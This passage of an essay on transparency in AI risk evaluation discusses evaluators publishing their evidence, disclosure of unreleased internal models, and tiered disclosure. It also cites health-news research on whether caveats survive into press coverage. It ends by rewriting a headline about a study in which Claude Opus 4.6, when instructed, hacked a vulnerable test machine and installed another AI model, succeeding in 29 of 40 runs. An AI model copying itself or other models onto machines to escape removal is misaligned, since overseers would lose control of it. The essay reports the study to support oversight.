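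Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdict. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and the science is too young for people to accept even a trusted evaluator's judgement without the evidence. If evaluators publish it, competitors can learn which safety methods work and independent scientists can disagree with the conclusions. Everyone can also see whether the evaluator did a good job. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing.

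Cotra works for METR, which would have more work if companies took this advice, but the advice would also expose METR's mistakes. She points to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, whose report included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code used. She claims that a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. That is a useful standard, but METR's November report doesn't meet it, as its own warning to readers shows.

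*Total research transparency would be nice* complains that evaluators must currently justify in advance why each piece of information they want to publish is closely connected to misalignment. A company could reverse this burden by making publication the default and giving a reason for each exception, so that hiding something would take it more work than releasing it.

Outside review is risky because every organisation that holds a company's secrets could leak them. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public AI models and had later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. Review is also slow, and a small number of evaluators may come to depend on continued access. The AEF-1 standard, mentioned in METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.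 Following such a standard would at least make reviews comparable.

### Models that the public cannot try

Thousands of people can test a company's claims about a model once it is released, but they can't do this for a model the company keeps internal. Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that seemed more powerful than Mythos and that the company did not plan to release. Without this disclosure, outsiders could not have known how advanced the company's models were.

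METR argued for such disclosure before the incidents of 2026. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, which it published in January 2025, compares AI companies with researchers who study dangerous pathogens and have to take precautions long before anything leaves the laboratory. A company that builds powerful models in secret exposes the public to risks without their knowledge or consent.

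METR proposes that developers share more about how they train their models and what their internal models can do, including models they never deploy. According to PulseAugur's summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR concedes that the information could leak to competitors and that developers might avoid looking for risks they would have to report.

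The second drawback is hard to fix. Suppose a company has to publish any dangerous-capability score above 50%. A model that would score 60% under thorough testing might score only 40% under half-hearted testing, and the company could then publish nothing. Requiring companies to publish every score and report how much effort they put into elicitation would remove much of the temptation to test half-heartedly. A company could still decline to run the test, so a law would have to require the testing as well.

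To keep sensitive information from competitors, METR suggests tiered disclosure, with the most sensitive details going only to governments, outside researchers or a trusted intermediary. This could help a regulator but would do little for public debate, since journalists would still depend on what others tell them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the unredacted METR report, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then judge the evidence on bottlenecks, though they would need technical staff to interpret it.

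### Do caveats reach the reader?

Better reports won't help much if the qualifications disappear on the way to the news. Health research offers the best evidence on this. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories. Many of the exaggerations were already in the press releases:

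| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, after an exaggerated release | News stories containing it, after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims that one thing causes another | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans from animal research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The study could not prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Adams, Challenger and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They suggested two kinds of change: headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence, and an explicit caveat, such as a statement that the study could not show cause and effect. Each release got one of these suggestions,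 both or neither.

News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had assigned the press release to make claims that matched the evidence, and 52% of the time otherwise. The difference was small partly because press offices had begun to write more cautiously in every group. When the researchers compared releases by their actual wording, the figures were 60% and 32%, but these groups were not randomly assigned. Careful wording did not reduce publicity, since 55% of releases got news coverage with or without the matched claims.

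Explicit caveats did worse, since only about 20% of news stories repeated one that appeared in the press release. This suggests that a laboratory should put the crucial condition into its main sentence, so that a journalist would have to rewrite the sentence to remove it. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex left the condition out of its main sentence.

AI news may work differently because journalists covering AI also get their information from social media, company essays and leaks, and because readers have stronger expectations about rogue machines than about vitamins. No published experiment seems to vary how an AI evaluation is worded and then measure what readers conclude about the system's autonomy. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments instead measured which dangers worried people. The standards for AI evaluations therefore rest mostly on expert opinion and evidence from other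 fields.

Such an experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show one group a typical headline about replication and another group a careful version, then ask both whether anybody had told the AI to copy itself. If 50% of the first group and 40% of the second got this wrong, about 400 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. They should also ask both groups whether AI has become better at replication, because wording that corrects one error might cause the opposite one.

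### Rewriting "AI clones itself 81% of the time"

This imaginary headline is close to what many people took from the Palisade study. An accurate version needs three sentences:

> In a test published in May 2026, researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to break into a computer they had deliberately left vulnerable and install another company's AI model on it. It succeeded in 29 of 40 runs. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded in 2 of 36, and six other models succeeded in between 0% and 27% of their runs. Nobody defended the target, and the researchers did not test whether the models would do this unasked or whether the copies would survive attempts to remove them.

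The first sentence includes the instruction and the easy target, so a journalist can't cut them without rewriting it. It also corrects the word "itself", which was wrong because Claude installed a Qwen model. The counts replace the 81% figure, which leaves out the four runs in which Claude refused, and they show how small the test was.

The second sentence names particular models instead of "AI" and shows how much they differed. Without the comparison with Claude Opus 4, the rewrite would include all the reasons for calm but omit the study's most worrying finding, the steep improvement.

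Three sentences are too long for a headline, but an editor could use "Told to hack a test machine, Claude installed another AI in 29 of 40 tries".
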